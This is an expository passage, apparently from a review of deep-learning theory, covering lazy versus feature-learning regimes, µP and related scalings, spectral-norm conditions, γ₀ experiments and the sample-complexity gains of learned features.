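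**Grokking.** Networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as addition on a clock face, sometimes memorise the training examples long before they suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Several groups have explained this delayed jump, called grokking, as a late transition from lazy training to feature learning. Kunin and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer by dividing only its embeddings by c. The embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input symbols and their positions, made up less than 6% of the weights. The team tried five values of c from 0.1 to 10 with each of five output scales from 0.5 to 1.5, training each combination from five random starts for up to 30,000 steps. Upstream networks in the feature-learning regime reached 99% accuracy on new examples soonest.

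The grokking result fits the lazy-to-rich explanation but doesn't rule out others. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports that grokking persisted even after careful tuning of the starting scale, and that the choice of embedding strongly affected the delay. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj and AlQuabeh, 2025) found that simple networks without embeddings could generalise immediately on the same kind of task, but adding embeddings caused a delay. It attributes the delay partly to rare symbols, whose embeddings receive few updates, and reports that giving the embeddings a separate learning rate shortened it. On this account, smaller starting embeddings could help because the embedding layer had been learning too slowly, whether or not the whole network was lazy.

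An upstream start also has risks. Xu and colleagues mention an example by Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion in which neurons with output weights at least as large as their first-layer weights condense early and training then converges to a poor solution. The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow, and Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that large steps and random batches break it.

### Smaller starting weights or a smaller multiplier

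A neuron turns at a rate proportional to k|a|/‖w‖, where k is the multiplier on its first layer, so shrinking the starting weights makes it turn faster and shrinking the multiplier makes it turn more slowly. The next table applies both changes to a ReLU network with LeCun's starting weights and 10,000 neurons, so √m is 100. The last column estimates the relative movement of the first layer by the end of training, ignoring constants.

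| Change | γ, γ′ | Turning speed at the start | Total relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| First-layer starting weights divided by 100 | 1, 0 | 100 | 1 |
| The same, with output weights multiplied by 100 | 1/2, −1/2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| First-layer multiplier of 1/100 | 1, 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The same, with first-layer starting weights multiplied by 100 | 1/2, 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |

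The starting function is unchanged in the third and fifth rows, but the first layer turns 10,000 times faster in one and 10,000 times more slowly in the other. The second and fourth rows have the same smaller starting function, but only the second reaches the critical regime. In the fourth, nearly all the learning happens in the output weights.

The third row also shows that speed alone doesn't produce feature learning. Its first layer turns fastest, but each neuron's contribution only has to change by about 1% before the network fits the data, so training ends with the directions still close to where they began. An upstream start therefore can't take a very wide network out of the linear regime if the overall scale is too large. At a smaller scale, the ratio decides the regime. With γ = 1.25, for instance, the first layer is lazy if γ′ is above 1/4 and condenses if γ′ is below it. This matches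 Kunin and colleagues' finding with 50 neurons that a large δ helped most when the overall scale was small.

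## 2020 onwards: a classification of scalings for deep networks

A network with two or more hidden layers contains weight matrices that grow with the width in both dimensions. Yang and Hu classified the possible scalings of such networks by writing every width-dependent choice as a power of m. From the exponents they computed a number, r, which determines whether the infinitely wide network learns features or behaves like a kernel method. The first layer has its own term in the formula for r because its fan-in is the input dimension d, which stays fixed as the width grows.

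### The family of scalings

Take a network with L hidden layers of width m:

h₁ = W₁x, hₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁σ(hₗ), f(x) = W_out σ(h_L).

Here hₗ is the list of all m pre-activations in layer l. Every layer has two exponents, and the network as a whole has a third:

- The trainable weights of a layer enter the formula with a multiplier of m^(−a).
- They start as Gaussian numbers with standard deviation m^(−b).
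- The learning rate is ηm^(−c) in all layers, where η does not depend on the width.

A single learning-rate exponent is enough because a and b can adjust each layer's effective learning rate separately. By the exchange rule for two-layer networks, raising a layer's a and lowering its b by the same amount slows that layer's training without changing the initial function.

In the table, a₁ and b₁ belong to the first layer, a_mid and b_mid to the matrices between hidden layers, and a_out and b_out to the output layer. (These exponents have nothing to do with the output weights aⱼ.)

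| | Standard | NTK | Mean-field (one hidden layer) | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1/2, 1/2 |
| a_mid, b_mid | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | – | 0, 1/2 |
| a_out, b_out | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite-width limit | Kernel | Kernel | Feature learning | Feature learning |

The standard parameterisation appears here with a learning rate proportional to 1/m, the largest at which it stays stable. Its value of r applies to networks with at least two hidden layers.

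### What r measures

During training, the activations in the last hidden layer change by about m^(−r). Following one gradient step through a layer gives the formula for r.

Consider a matrix between two hidden layers. Let z be the activations that enter it, and g the gradient of the output with respect to the pre-activations that leave it. A step on an example whose output falls short by e adds a multiple of the matrix gzᵀ to the weights. If the next forward pass brings in activations z̄, the pre-activations change by

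Δh ≈ ηe · m^(−c) · m^(−2a_mid) · (z·z̄) · g.

The multiplier counts twice, as in the two-layer formula. The product z·z̄ is a sum over m neurons, and its terms do not cancel because the activations before and after the step are similar. The sum therefore grows like m and contributes −1 to the exponent.

The gradient g has about the same size as the output weights, which it passes through on the way back. Including their multiplier, these weights have a random starting part of size m^(−(a_out+b_out)) and a learned part of size m^(−(2a_out+c)). The larger part dominates, so g has size m^(−s) with

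s = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c).

Collecting the exponents gives r_mid = s + c − 1 + 2a_mid for a middle layer.

In the first layer, z is the input. The product x·x′ has d terms and does not grow with the width, so the −1 is missing and r₁ = s + c + 2a₁. The same expression determines whether the first layer of a two-layer network learns features.

The last hidden layer changes as soon as any layer before it does, so r is the smaller of r₁ and r_mid. In Yang and Hu's form,

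r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min(2a₁ + 1, 2a_mid).

The 1 added to 2a₁ cancels the −1 for the first layer.

For the NTK parameterisation, s = min(1/2, 1) = 1/2, so r = 1/2 + 0 − 1 + min(1, 1) = 1/2, and the activations change by about 1/√m. For µP, both candidates for s equal 1, so r = 1 + 0 − 1 + min(0, 0) = 0, and the change does not shrink with width.

### Stability, and the freedom it leaves the first layer

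Not every choice of exponents gives a usable network. Yang and Hu call a parameterisation stable if three conditions hold:

- Hidden pre-activations start at order 1 and the output does not start out growing with m. This requires a₁ + b₁ = 0, a_mid + b_mid = 1/2 and a_out + b_out ≥ 1/2.
- The features do not blow up during training, so r ≥ 0.
- The output does not blow up either. This requires 2a_out + c ≥ 1 for the change in the output weights, and a_out + b_out + r ≥ 1 for the effect of the changed features on the starting output weights.

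If both inequalities in the last condition are strict, training does not change the output in the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu call the parameterisation trivial. All four schemes in the table satisfy the conditions and are nontrivial.

The requirement a₁ + b₁ = 0 rules out dividing the first layer by √m without enlarging its weights (a₁ = 1/2, b₁ = 0). It also rules out Glorot initialization in a very wide first layer, where the pre-activations vanish too.

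Only a₁ remains free, and it determines b₁. Within this family, a width factor on the first layer therefore affects how fast that layer trains but not the function at initialization. In a deep NTK network, dividing the first layer by √m and enlarging its initial weights to compensate raises r₁ from 1/2 to 3/2. The first layer then hardly trains, but r stays at 1/2 because the middle layers move as before. Multiplying by √m and shrinking the initial weights lowers r₁ to −1/2, and the features blow up.

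### Feature learning or a kernel, but never both

Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial parameterisation falls into one of two classes. If r = 0, it learns features, and its feature kernel changes during training. If r > 0, it is in the kernel regime, meaning that a fixed kernel K gives every training step:

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) + ηK(x, xₜ)eₜ,

where xₜ is the example used at step t and eₜ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for half the squared error is the shortfall.

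The theorem is more than a definition because it rules out infinite-width limits between the two classes. One such limit would be a network that follows its second-order approximation around the starting weights, with a kernel that changes in some simple way. This can't occur because if the features stop moving in the limit, the higher-order corrections vanish too.

When r > 0, the kernel arises as it does in two-layer networks, with only the first-order effects of the vanishing changes remaining in the sum over neurons.

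Yang and Hu use a tanh network in which only a middle layer trains to illustrate why no kernel can describe training when r = 0. In the first step, the pre-activations change by an amount of order 1, proportional to η. Under a kernel, the output would also change in proportion to η, however large η is. But tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the output cannot keep growing.

A full proof has to follow the network through many steps. Yang and Hu use a technique called Tensor Programs, which rests on the observation that the m entries of any activation or gradient vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, at every step of training. One random variable can then stand for the whole vector. For a two-layer µP network with a single input number, a random pair (U, V) represents the neurons. U and V start as independent standard Gaussians and follow

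Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ + ηeₜxₜVₜσ′(Uₜxₜ), Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + ηeₜσ(Uₜxₜ),

with output fₜ(x) = E[Vₜσ(Uₜx)]. This is the mean-field limit in discrete steps.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze because training uses each middle weight matrix W in the forward pass and its transpose in the backward pass. After one update, the next forward pass contains the product WWᵀg. Each entry of this product is the corresponding entry of g times a sum of m squared weights, plus cross terms. The squared weights have mean 1/m, so their sum tends to 1 as m grows, and the cross terms become Gaussian noise. In the limit, the product is therefore g plus Gaussian noise. If the backward pass used an independent matrix instead of Wᵀ, the g term would vanish and training would follow a different limit.

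### Limits of the theorem

The proof covers tanh and a smoothed version of ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most nonlinear activation functions, but it fails for linear networks. Training only the first layer of a two-layer linear network can change its hidden activations by order 1 while the output still follows a fixed kernel, so the network belongs to both classes.

The theorem also requires the number of training steps to stay fixed as the width grows, so it does not cover runs that lengthen with the width. Yang and Hu mention an example, a toy model by Lewkowycz and co-authors that leaves the kernel regime at a large learning rate after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width.

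Feature learning also restricts the initial function, as it does in two-layer networks. With r = 0, the last stability condition becomes a_out + b_out ≥ 1, so the output of an infinitely wide feature-learning network is zero at initialization. The trained function is deterministic too, so Neal's Bayesian interpretation of wide random networks does not apply.

r = 0 guarantees only that the last hidden layer changes. In the limit, any layer whose own exponent is above zero effectively keeps its initial weights, and this can include the first layer.

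### Why the standard parameterisation is lazy

The smallest example has three weight matrices and no nonlinearity, f(x) = VWUx. The entries of U have variance 1, and those of W and V have variance 1/m. Suppose that only W trains, with learning rate η, and write h = Ux. One step changes the middle layer's output by ηe(h·h)Vᵀ, and the network's output by

Δf = ηe(V·V)(h·h).

V·V is a sum of m squares of size 1/m, so it is about 1, while h·h grows like m. The output therefore moves by about ηm, and η must shrink like 1/m to keep this change bounded. At that learning rate, each entry of the middle layer changes by about 1/√m, the size of an entry of V. Yang and Hu prove the same for networks of any depth: the standard parameterisation allows a learning rate of at most order 1/m, and at that rate it is in the kernel regime.

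The exchange rule connects this result to a first layer divided by √m. If we give every layer of the standard network an extra multiplier of 1/√m, multiply all starting weights by √m and multiply the learning rate by m, training does not change, and the learning rate becomes constant in m. The middle and output layers are then ordinary NTK layers, with unit-variance weights and a multiplier of 1/√m. The first layer has the same multiplier, but its weights start at size √m.

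At its largest stable learning rate, the standard parameterisation is thus the NTK parameterisation with the first layer divided by √m and the weights enlarged to compensate. Under the standard parameterisation, the first-layer pre-activations move by only about m^(−3/2), or one millionth at a width of 10,000. The first layer learns slowly because it shares a single learning rate with the wide layers, which need that rate to be reduced to 1/m, even though its own fan-in does not grow with width.

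Standard networks of ordinary width can still learn features, because at a width of 1,000, 1/√m is about 0.03 and the constant in front of it can be large. The argument also assumes plain gradient descent, one learning rate for all layers, and the full alignment that Everett and colleagues later questioned.

### From the standard parameterisation to µP

Yang and Hu repair the standard parameterisation in two steps. They first divide the output by √m, which makes a constant learning rate stable. In the example with three matrices, the middle layer and the output then both change by order 1.

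With a learning rate of 1/√m, the features of the unmodified standard network would move just as far in the first step, but the network's output would grow like √m. As in two-layer networks, a lower learning rate cannot replace smaller output weights.

The second step rescales the first layer. Dividing the output makes the gradient that reaches this layer small, about 1/m per neuron. In a middle layer, the update sums over m incoming activations, which compensates for the small gradient, but the first layer sums over only d inputs, so its pre-activations would still change by about 1/m. To correct this, Yang and Hu multiply the first layer by √m and give its weights variance 1/m instead of 1, which makes the layer train m times faster.

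The table gives the change that each layer's own update causes in its pre-activations, at a width of 10,000 and without constants.

| Parameterisation | First layer | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1/m | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| NTK | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard with output divided by √m, constant learning rate | 0.0001 | 1 |
| µP | 1 | 1 |

The network in the third row meets the definition of feature learning, since r = 0, but its first layer is effectively frozen. In µP, every layer changes as much as it can without a blow-up. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable parameterisation in the family with this property, apart from the equivalent forms that the exchange rule produces. One of these forms has no width factor on the first layer. It is the NTK parameterisation with its output divided by another √m and its learning rate multiplied by m.

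### Deep mean-field networks that start stuck

Several groups had already extended the mean-field limit to deep networks, often by dividing the sums in every layer after the first by m. Yang and Hu point out that with ordinary random weights, this can leave the function stuck at its starting value. The random terms in each sum largely cancel, so each middle layer shrinks both the signal and the gradient passing back through it by a factor of √m. At a width of 10,000, two middle layers shrink both by a factor of 10,000.

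*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work, which found that features and gradients collapse to zero in mean-field networks deeper than four layers. A modified version, the integrable parameterisation, still starts at a stationary point. µP avoids the problem by putting the extra factor of 1/√m on the output only.

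Another proposal, by Fang and co-authors, was to choose the starting weights by solving a regression problem instead of drawing them at random. Yang and Hu report that in their trials, ordinary Gaussian starting weights performed much better than mean-field ones.

### The tests of 2020

Yang and Hu tested the predicted learning rates on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks of two hidden layers, trained with squared error at several widths. The largest learning rate that still worked fell as 1/m in the standard parameterisation and stayed constant in µP. This confirms the stability bound even for ReLU, which the proof does not cover, but the experiment did not measure features.

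Testing the infinite-width limits themselves was harder. With a polynomial activation function, the exact formula for the output involves polynomials whose degree doubles at every training step, so Yang and Hu could compute the limits of nonlinear networks for only a few steps. For those steps, the computed losses agreed with those of real networks with 1,024 or 4,096 neurons per layer. For realistic tasks, they used two-layer linear networks, whose µP limit is equivalent to a small finite network.

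One of these tasks was Word2Vec, which uses the network's hidden activations as word vectors. Yang and Hu scored the vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". They used two collections of Wikipedia text: text8, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and the larger fil9, with 142,276.

| Text | µP, width 256 | µP, width 1,024 | µP, infinite width | NTK, infinite width |
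|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the theory without any training, because word vectors stay random in the NTK limit and predicting with them amounts to guessing from the whole vocabulary. The comparison shows that this limit is a useless model of Word2Vec, but it doesn't measure how badly an NTK network of ordinary width would do. In µP, accuracy rose with width toward the infinite limit, though going from 1,024 neurons to infinite width added less than one percentage point.

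The other task used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A network is given one example each of five unfamiliar characters and must then recognise new drawings of them, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Yang and Hu trained with MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. The kernel limit of the linear network reached 41.68%. A µP network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.54%, and wider ones approached the accuracy of the µP limit from below. The µP limit also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so learned features mattered more on this task than a nonlinear activation function.

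Both tasks were chosen because they depend on learned features. Yang and Hu also proved a stronger result about transfer learning in general. Training a network in the NTK limit on one task gives it no advantage over starting from random weights on the next, even if the second round of training adjusts every layer.

### µP as a condition on matrix sizes

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived µP again with elementary linear algebra. They measure a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Their condition is that in every layer, both the weights and each update should have a spectral norm of about

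√(fan-out/fan-in).

A vector with n entries of size 1 has length √n. A layer that turns fan-in entries of size 1 into fan-out entries of size 1 must therefore multiply the length of its input by √(fan-out/fan-in). A weight update that changes each output entry by order 1 must multiply the input's length by a factor of the same order.

The spectral norm is an upper limit on how much a matrix can lengthen a vector, and a typical vector might fall far short of it. The gradient update from one example reaches this limit when applied to its own input z, because the update is the outer product gzᵀ, which lengthens no vector by a larger factor than z. The update from a batch is an average of such products, so the alignment is less perfect. Yang and colleagues measured this alignment in networks with 300 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10. Even for large batches, the updates acted mainly along fewer than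 ten of a possible 300 directions and stayed well aligned with the incoming activations.

To satisfy the condition with ordinary settings, one needs two estimates. A Gaussian matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ₀ has a spectral norm of about σ₀(√fan-in + √fan-out). The gradient has a spectral norm of about √(fan-in/fan-out) if each layer's update is to change the loss by order 1. The learning rate must then be proportional to fan-out/fan-in. For a network with d inputs and one output, this gives:

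| Layer | Spectral norm | Starting size of the weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (d to m) | √(m/d) | 1/√d | m/d |
| Middle (m to m) | 1 | 1/√m | 1 |
| Output (m to 1) | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m |

The same formula now covers every layer, and the first layer differs only in its shape. For MNIST images with 784 pixels and a width of 10,000, the first layer's spectral norm should be about 3.6 and its learning rate 12.8 times that of a middle layer. Dividing this layer by √m without enlarging its weights would reduce the norm to 0.036. The factor of √m in µP is equivalent to the learning rate of m/d, because the exchange rule turns a learning rate proportional to m into a multiplier of √m with smaller starting weights.

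The same comparison shows what is wrong with the NTK parameterisation. Its learning rate for the first layer corresponds to 1/d, which is m times too small. Its output weights are √m times larger than the condition prescribes, which makes the gradient reaching the first layer √m times larger. This only partly offsets the small learning rate, so the first layer's update is still too small by a factor of √m.

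Spectral norms also clarify the common statement that the weights of a wide network barely move. In a middle layer under µP, each weight starts at about 1/√m and changes by only about 1/m, yet the whole update has a spectral norm of the same order as the starting matrix. This happens because the effects of the random starting weights largely cancel, while those of the small changes add up. In the first layer, each weight starts at about 1/√d and changes by about 1/d. Neither size depends on the width, so even individual first-layer weights change noticeably in a wide network.

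The condition gives the largest updates that are safe at any width, but feature learning can occur with smaller ones. Yang and colleagues note that if the first layer trains at the prescribed rate and all later layers stay fixed, every hidden layer's features still change, because the first layer's changes pass through the rest of the network. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes newer optimisers, such as Muon and Scion, that build the spectral norm into the update.

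### Proofs of convergence

Learning features does not guarantee a good fit. Chen and colleagues showed that if training converges in an infinitely wide µP network of any depth, it converges to a global minimum. This extends a similar guarantee by Chizat and Bach for two-layer mean-field networks.

The key step is that the features of different training examples stay linearly independent in every layer, however far they move. Each update to the output weights is a sum over the examples of each example's features multiplied by its error. Once training has stopped and the weights no longer change, this sum must be zero. If the features are linearly independent, every error must then be zero, so the network fits all its training data.

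The proof requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, the sigmoid or SiLU, so it excludes ReLU. It also requires that no two training inputs are perpendicular and that certain inner products differ in size. Random data satisfy both conditions with probability 1. The theorem applies only at infinite width, and it does not show that training stops or how long it takes.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers of 8 to 4,096 neurons on ten CIFAR-10 images. With SiLU, the features under µP moved by a similar amount at every width and remained diverse. In the standard and NTK parameterisations they also remained diverse but moved less as the width grew, and in the integrable parameterisation they moved but collapsed toward each other. With tanh, the diversity fell gradually with width even under µP. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that the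 features are independent but doesn't guarantee a minimum degree of independence. A network whose features are almost dependent could still take a very long time to fit its data.

For the standard and NTK parameterisations, most convergence proofs assume that the weights stay near their starting values. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for a noisy gradient flow that adds random motion to the weights and penalises their size. If the network is wide enough and its activation function is smooth, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the amount of noise. The rate is proportional to m in the standard parameterisation and does not depend on m in the NTK parameterisation. This matches Yang and Hu's result that the standard network needs a learning rate m times smaller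 when trained in discrete steps.

In experiments with the standard parameterisation, Tsipory and colleagues found that the gradients of the output moved away from their starting values, so training was not lazy in the usual sense. That alone is weak evidence of feature learning, because the noise and the penalty together gradually replace the starting weights with new random ones of the same size, which would change the gradients even if the network learned nothing from its data.

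## 2022 to 2026: one number for the strength of feature learning, and what it buys

µP determines how a network's settings change with width, but it leaves open the constants in front of the powers of m. One of these constants divides the output, and it controls how strongly an infinitely wide network learns features. Geiger and colleagues had already varied it in 2020 by changing their output factor α. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, built it into the equations of the infinite-width limit as a number γ₀. Values near zero give a fixed kernel, 1 gives the limit that Yang and Hu had derived, and larger values give stronger feature learning.

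### Three demands on a wide network

In their lecture notes, Pehlevan and Bordelon divide the output by γ = γ₀m^δ. Each layer has a multiplier of m^(−a) and starting weights of variance m^(−b). (Yang and Hu define b by the standard deviation, so theirs is half as large.) The learning rate is η₀γ²m^(−c), where γ² offsets the slowdown from dividing the output. This γ is unrelated to the exponent γ in the phase diagram of two-layer ReLU networks.

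Three demands then determine the exponents:

- Pre-activations must start at order 1. This requires 2a + b = 1 in layers that sum over m neurons, and 2a₁ + b₁ = 0 in the first layer, which sums over d inputs.
- The output must move at a rate of order 1. A layer with m inputs contributes m^(1−2a−c) to this rate and the first layer contributes m^(−2a₁−c), so 2a + c = 1 and 2a₁ + c = 0.
- The hidden pre-activations must move at a rate of order 1. Under the conditions above, they move at a rate of about γ/√m in every layer, which is γ₀m^(δ−1/2), so δ = 1/2.

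The last condition contains √m because each neuron's influence on the output, before the division by γ, is about 1/√m. That undivided output is a random sum of m terms with a total size of about 1. If δ is below 1/2, the features freeze as the network widens, and δ = 0 is the NTK parameterisation. If δ is above 1/2, the features move faster in wider networks.

The conditions tie the first layer's multiplier to the learning rate. With δ = 1/2, the multiplier is m^(c/2) and the learning rate is proportional to m^(1−c), so the learning rate times the square of the multiplier is always proportional to m. The exponent c remains free, and the networks given by different values of c all train identically. The table shows three of them.

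| Exponent a | First-layer multiplier | Starting size of first-layer weights | Middle-layer multiplier | Starting size of middle-layer weights | Learning rate proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (µP) | √m | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | m |
| 1 | 1/√m | √m | 1/m | √m | m² |

The network in the last row divides its first layer by √m and still learns features exactly as µP does, but it needs a learning rate that is 100 million times a constant at a width of 10,000.

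The same family also appears in predictive coding, a biologically inspired training method in which neurons adjust their activities to reduce prediction errors between neighbouring layers before the weights change. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved that, for linear networks, the three demands lead to the same exponents as in ordinary training. In these networks, predictive coding effectively minimises the usual loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. Within the family, this number approaches 1 as the width grows, so the gradients converge to the ordinary ones. Innocenti and colleagues also measured close agreement between the two methods' gradients in wide convolutional networks and transformers, which their proof does not cover.

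### Counting the degrees of freedom

Karkada reaches the same conclusion by counting. A linear network with three weight matrices has nine adjustable quantities, three for each layer: its multiplier, the starting size of its weights, and how far its output moves in a training step. To train well, the network must meet six conditions. The final output must move by order 1 (one condition), the change in each layer must affect the loss by order 1 (three), and each matrix after the first must contribute noticeably to the change in its own layer, so that no layer is effectively frozen (two). Keeping the activations of the two hidden layers at order 1 adds two more conditions, which leaves one quantity free.

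Karkada calls the remaining quantity the richness, r. The vector of changes in a hidden layer's m activations has a norm of about m^r. Each activation therefore changes by about 1/√m when r = 0, as in the NTK parameterisation, and by order 1 when r = 1/2, as in µP. This r equals δ and increases as feature learning gets stronger, whereas Yang and Hu's r decreases and is zero for µP.

As in two-layer networks, the features can move further only if the weights or multipliers later in the network are smaller, because each layer's effect on the loss has to stay at order 1. Karkada's argument is informal and covers only the first steps of training, so it doesn't show how good the final solution is.

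At infinite width, feature learning appears abruptly at r = 1/2, but varying the constant γ₀ restores a smooth transition.

### The equation for a pre-activation

As in Tensor Programs, one typical neuron can stand for a whole layer of the infinitely wide network. For a two-layer network trained by gradient flow on n examples, Pehlevan and Bordelon's equation for its pre-activation is

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + (η₀γ₀/n) ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ eᵢ(s) a(s) σ′(h(xᵢ, s)) (x·xᵢ/d) ds.

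The first term is the neuron's random starting value at the input x. The second adds up what the neuron has learned by time t. Here eᵢ(s) is how far the output on example i falls short of its target at time s, a(s) is the neuron's output weight at that time, and x·xᵢ/d measures how similar x is to example i. The output weight follows a similar equation, also with γ₀ multiplying the learned part.

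The output itself moves at the rate

df(x)/dt = (η₀/n) Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t),

where the tangent kernel Kₜ is an average over the neurons at time t. There is no γ₀ in front of this sum. If γ₀ tends to zero, every neuron keeps its starting value and Kₜ stays constant, but the output still learns at an ordinary speed. This is the lazy limit. A small positive γ₀, such as 0.01, lets the features move by about 1% of their size in the time that the output needs to fit most of the data.

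In deeper networks, the starting value becomes a random Gaussian function of time, because it depends on the previous layer's activations, which are also changing. Its covariance is the previous layer's feature kernel, evaluated at pairs of times as well as pairs of inputs. Another term accounts for the use of the same weight matrix in the forward and backward passes. The kernels determine how the neurons behave, and averaging over those neurons must give back the same kernels. Physicists call this a dynamical mean-field theory. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve it by guessing the kernels, simulating a sample of neurons, recomputing the kernels from that sample and repeating.

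The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of training steps, whereas the time for the exact calculation with Tensor Programs grows exponentially. It still takes a lot of computation, because each kernel needs an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of times. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel is a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix. The theory also assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows.

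In Bordelon and Pehlevan's experiments, the solutions predicted the training of wide networks where simpler approximations, including the fixed kernel and a correction to it for small γ₀, failed. When they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR images with the same γ₀, the loss and the kernels developed in the same way at every width.

### From lazy to very rich training

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues tested the effect of γ₀ experimentally in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They put networks in µP, further divided the output by γ₀, and searched for a suitable learning rate at each value of γ₀ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. They subtracted the starting output and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on fresh images at every step. The tasks were MNIST-1M and CIFAR-5M, enlarged versions of the standard image sets, and TinyImageNet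 with strong random alterations. The networks ranged from fully connected networks to vision transformers.

The best learning rate depended on γ₀ in two different ways. It was proportional to γ₀² in lazy networks and to γ₀^(2/L) in very rich ones, where L is the number of weight layers. A model with a single weight w explains both powers. Let its output be (w^L − 1)/γ₀, start it at w = 1 and train it to output 1. Training ends at w = (1 + γ₀)^(1/L), where the loss has a curvature of

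L²w^(2L−2)/γ₀².

Training is stable only if the learning rate is less than 2 divided by the curvature. For small γ₀, the weight ends near 1, so the largest stable learning rate is proportional to γ₀². For large γ₀, the weight has to grow to about γ₀^(1/L), which raises the curvature and lowers the limit to about γ₀^(2/L).

The next table compares the weight in this model with learning rates from the experiments. The network was convolutional, with four weight layers and a width of 96, and was trained on CIFAR-5M with squared error. The rates are the second-highest in the search at which training still converged.

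| γ₀ | Final weight in the model, L = 4 | Learning rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.000025 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.01 | 1.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Each hundredfold increase in γ₀ on the lazy side multiplies the learning rate by 10,000. The same increase between the last two rows multiplies it by only 10, as the formula predicts for L = 4.

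As in Geiger and colleagues' networks, the loss of a very rich network stays flat at first and then drops, sometimes in several stages. The flat period lasts a number of steps proportional to γ₀ divided by the learning rate, which limits how large γ₀ can usefully be. With four weight layers and T training steps, the model's limit is about T². Above that, any learning rate low enough for stable training is too low for the loss to start dropping within T steps.

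An experimenter who changes γ₀ without retuning the learning rate could therefore mistake slow training for bad features. At γ₀ = 10,000, the plateau would last about 300 times longer with a learning rate of 3, which works at γ₀ = 1, than with a rate of 1,000.

With suitable learning rates and enough training, networks with large γ₀ matched or beat those with γ₀ = 1. Lazy networks did worse, and their loss curves looked different. Above some value of γ₀, stronger feature learning brought little extra benefit. When training stopped early, an intermediate γ₀ was best.

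Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks trained with different values of γ₀ learn the same function. After 20,000 steps, they compared pairs of networks by correlating their outputs for the correct class of unseen images. The correlation was 0.99 between two lazy networks (γ₀ = 0.001 and 0.01) and 0.96 between two very rich ones (γ₀ = 100 and 1,000), but only 0.71 between a lazy network and a very rich one. The exact value of γ₀ therefore has little effect on the learned function on either side of the transition, and beyond a certain strength it mostly changes how long training takes.

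Earlier studies had found that strong feature learning can hurt. For example, Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks predicted better when lazy. Those studies trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of images, which can cause overfitting. Atanasov and colleagues deliberately removed this source of overfitting, so their results apply to training runs that rarely repeat data, as is usual for large models. The results don't show that a large γ₀ is better for a fixed set of 10,000 images.

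### How many examples each regime needs

The clearest advantage of learned features is that they can reduce the number of examples a network needs. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, work through a target that depends on a single direction β in a space of d dimensions:

y(x) = ½(β·x)².

The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in every direction. The network averages m neurons with the activation function σ(z) = z + z²/2, multiplies the average by a scale α and trains only the first layer. Its starting tangent kernel, leaving out the constant factor from the scale, is

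K(x, x′) = x·x′ + (x·x′)².

This kernel treats all directions alike, including β. Its eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions and 2/d² for quadratic ones. The number of examples a kernel method needs is roughly one over the eigenvalue of the target function, or d²/2 for the quadratic target here. That is also about the number of independent quadratic functions of d variables. With d = 100, a lazy network needs about 5,000 examples.

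A network that learns features needs far fewer examples. The matrix M = (1/m) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ records the directions in which the neurons point. It starts as the identity, which weights every direction equally, and lines up with ββᵀ during training. The quadratic part of the tangent kernel is (x·x′)(xᵀMx′), so as M changes, the kernel becomes more sensitive to β and less sensitive to the other 99 directions. The network then only has to find the d numbers in β, which takes on the order of d examples.

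The gap widens for more complicated targets. According to Kumar and colleagues, the tangent kernel needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, whereas earlier work found cases in which two-layer networks needed only on the order of d. If the constants are moderate, the kernel would need about a million examples for a cubic with d = 100, and the network would need hundreds in such cases.

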